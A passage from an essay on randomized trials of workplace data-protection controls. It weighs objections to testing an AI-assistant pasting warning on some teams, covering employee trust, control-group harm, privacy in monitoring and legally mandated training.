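None of these requires new research staff, but the first needs software that can detect customer data without showing a warning. The company should repeat the measurements a year later with the same survey wording and detector settings.

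### Objections

AI tools change quickly, but controls on them can be tested quickly too. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a randomized experiment on ways of working with AI among 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc. Both interventions fit into a single day. The warning test takes about three months. If the company upgrades its approved assistant during that time, both groups get the upgrade, so the comparison remains fair.

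It is harder to know whether the result will still apply a year later, when the AI tools may have changed. For example, a warning against pasting customer data into an assistant doesn't help if the assistant can open the customer database itself. A company can keep checking by withholding each new control from a small random group of teams for its first month and comparing them with the teams that have it.

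Covert tests may damage trust, though the evidence from phishing tests is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed the tests as a chance to learn, and studies that found stress and fatigue. But the warning test doesn't have to deceive anyone. The company can announce that it will try different versions of its data-protection software over the next three months, without saying which team has which. The announcement may make everyone more careful, so the test could understate how common pasting usually is, but both groups hear the same announcement.

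If a test requires deception, Le recommends getting approval from an ethics board beforehand and giving staff an explanation afterward. Nezhad and colleagues got approval from their university's review board and told the students only at the end that the study concerned privacy.

The hospital trial shows how a control group can harm the people in it and those they affect. The hospital watched 225 employees make 326 more intrusions into patients' records without intervening. When the trial ended, it disciplined all the offenders, including those it had never warned. The trial was also larger than it needed to be, since 79 people per group would have been enough to detect a halving of repeat offenses, from 40% to 20%.

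A company that tests an AI warning on only some employees would allow leaks that the warning could have prevented. In the main example, about 80 more people a month would paste customer data in the unwarned group than in the warned one. The company can limit the harm by blocking the most sensitive data, such as health records and passwords, for everyone, and by agreeing in advance to end the test early if the warning's benefit is large. In the EU it should also take legal advice, since logging a leak of personal data may start the 72-hour reporting deadline. It should promise not to punish anyone on the basis of the test.

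*Monitoring invades employees' privacy.* Stegman, Trottier and colleagues (2022), in *My Privacy for their Security*, see this mainly as a communication problem. The employees they studied understood why security software collects data, but many had heard nothing about what it collected, and those who had been told something often underestimated how much it collected. They conclude that this erodes trust in both the software and the employer.

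The test needs less data than many companies already collect. The software can record whether each person sent customer data that month without keeping the text. Rutterford and colleagues describe a valid method that reduces each team to a single figure, so the analyst would see 264 team percentages and no individual records. An outside partner can also help protect employees' privacy. In the first ETH trial, the company ran the phishing tests itself, and Lain and colleagues received anonymized data only after the tests had ended. In some countries, such as Germany, employee representatives also have a legal say in monitoring technology.

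Some controls are legally required whatever their effect. If the law requires training, a company can't leave half its staff untrained for comparison. But the law rarely specifies the course, so the company can randomly assign staff to two versions. Le describes a trial by Glas and colleagues in which 144 students took either an existing cybersecurity exercise or a redesigned one. The redesigned version taught students just as much in less time, which is a real gain for a compulsory course.

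A company can also randomize the order in which teams receive a required control, as long as every team has it by the legal deadline. If the control turns out to have no effect, the company must still keep it, but it knows it needs another way to prevent the harm and can spend no more on the control than the law requires.
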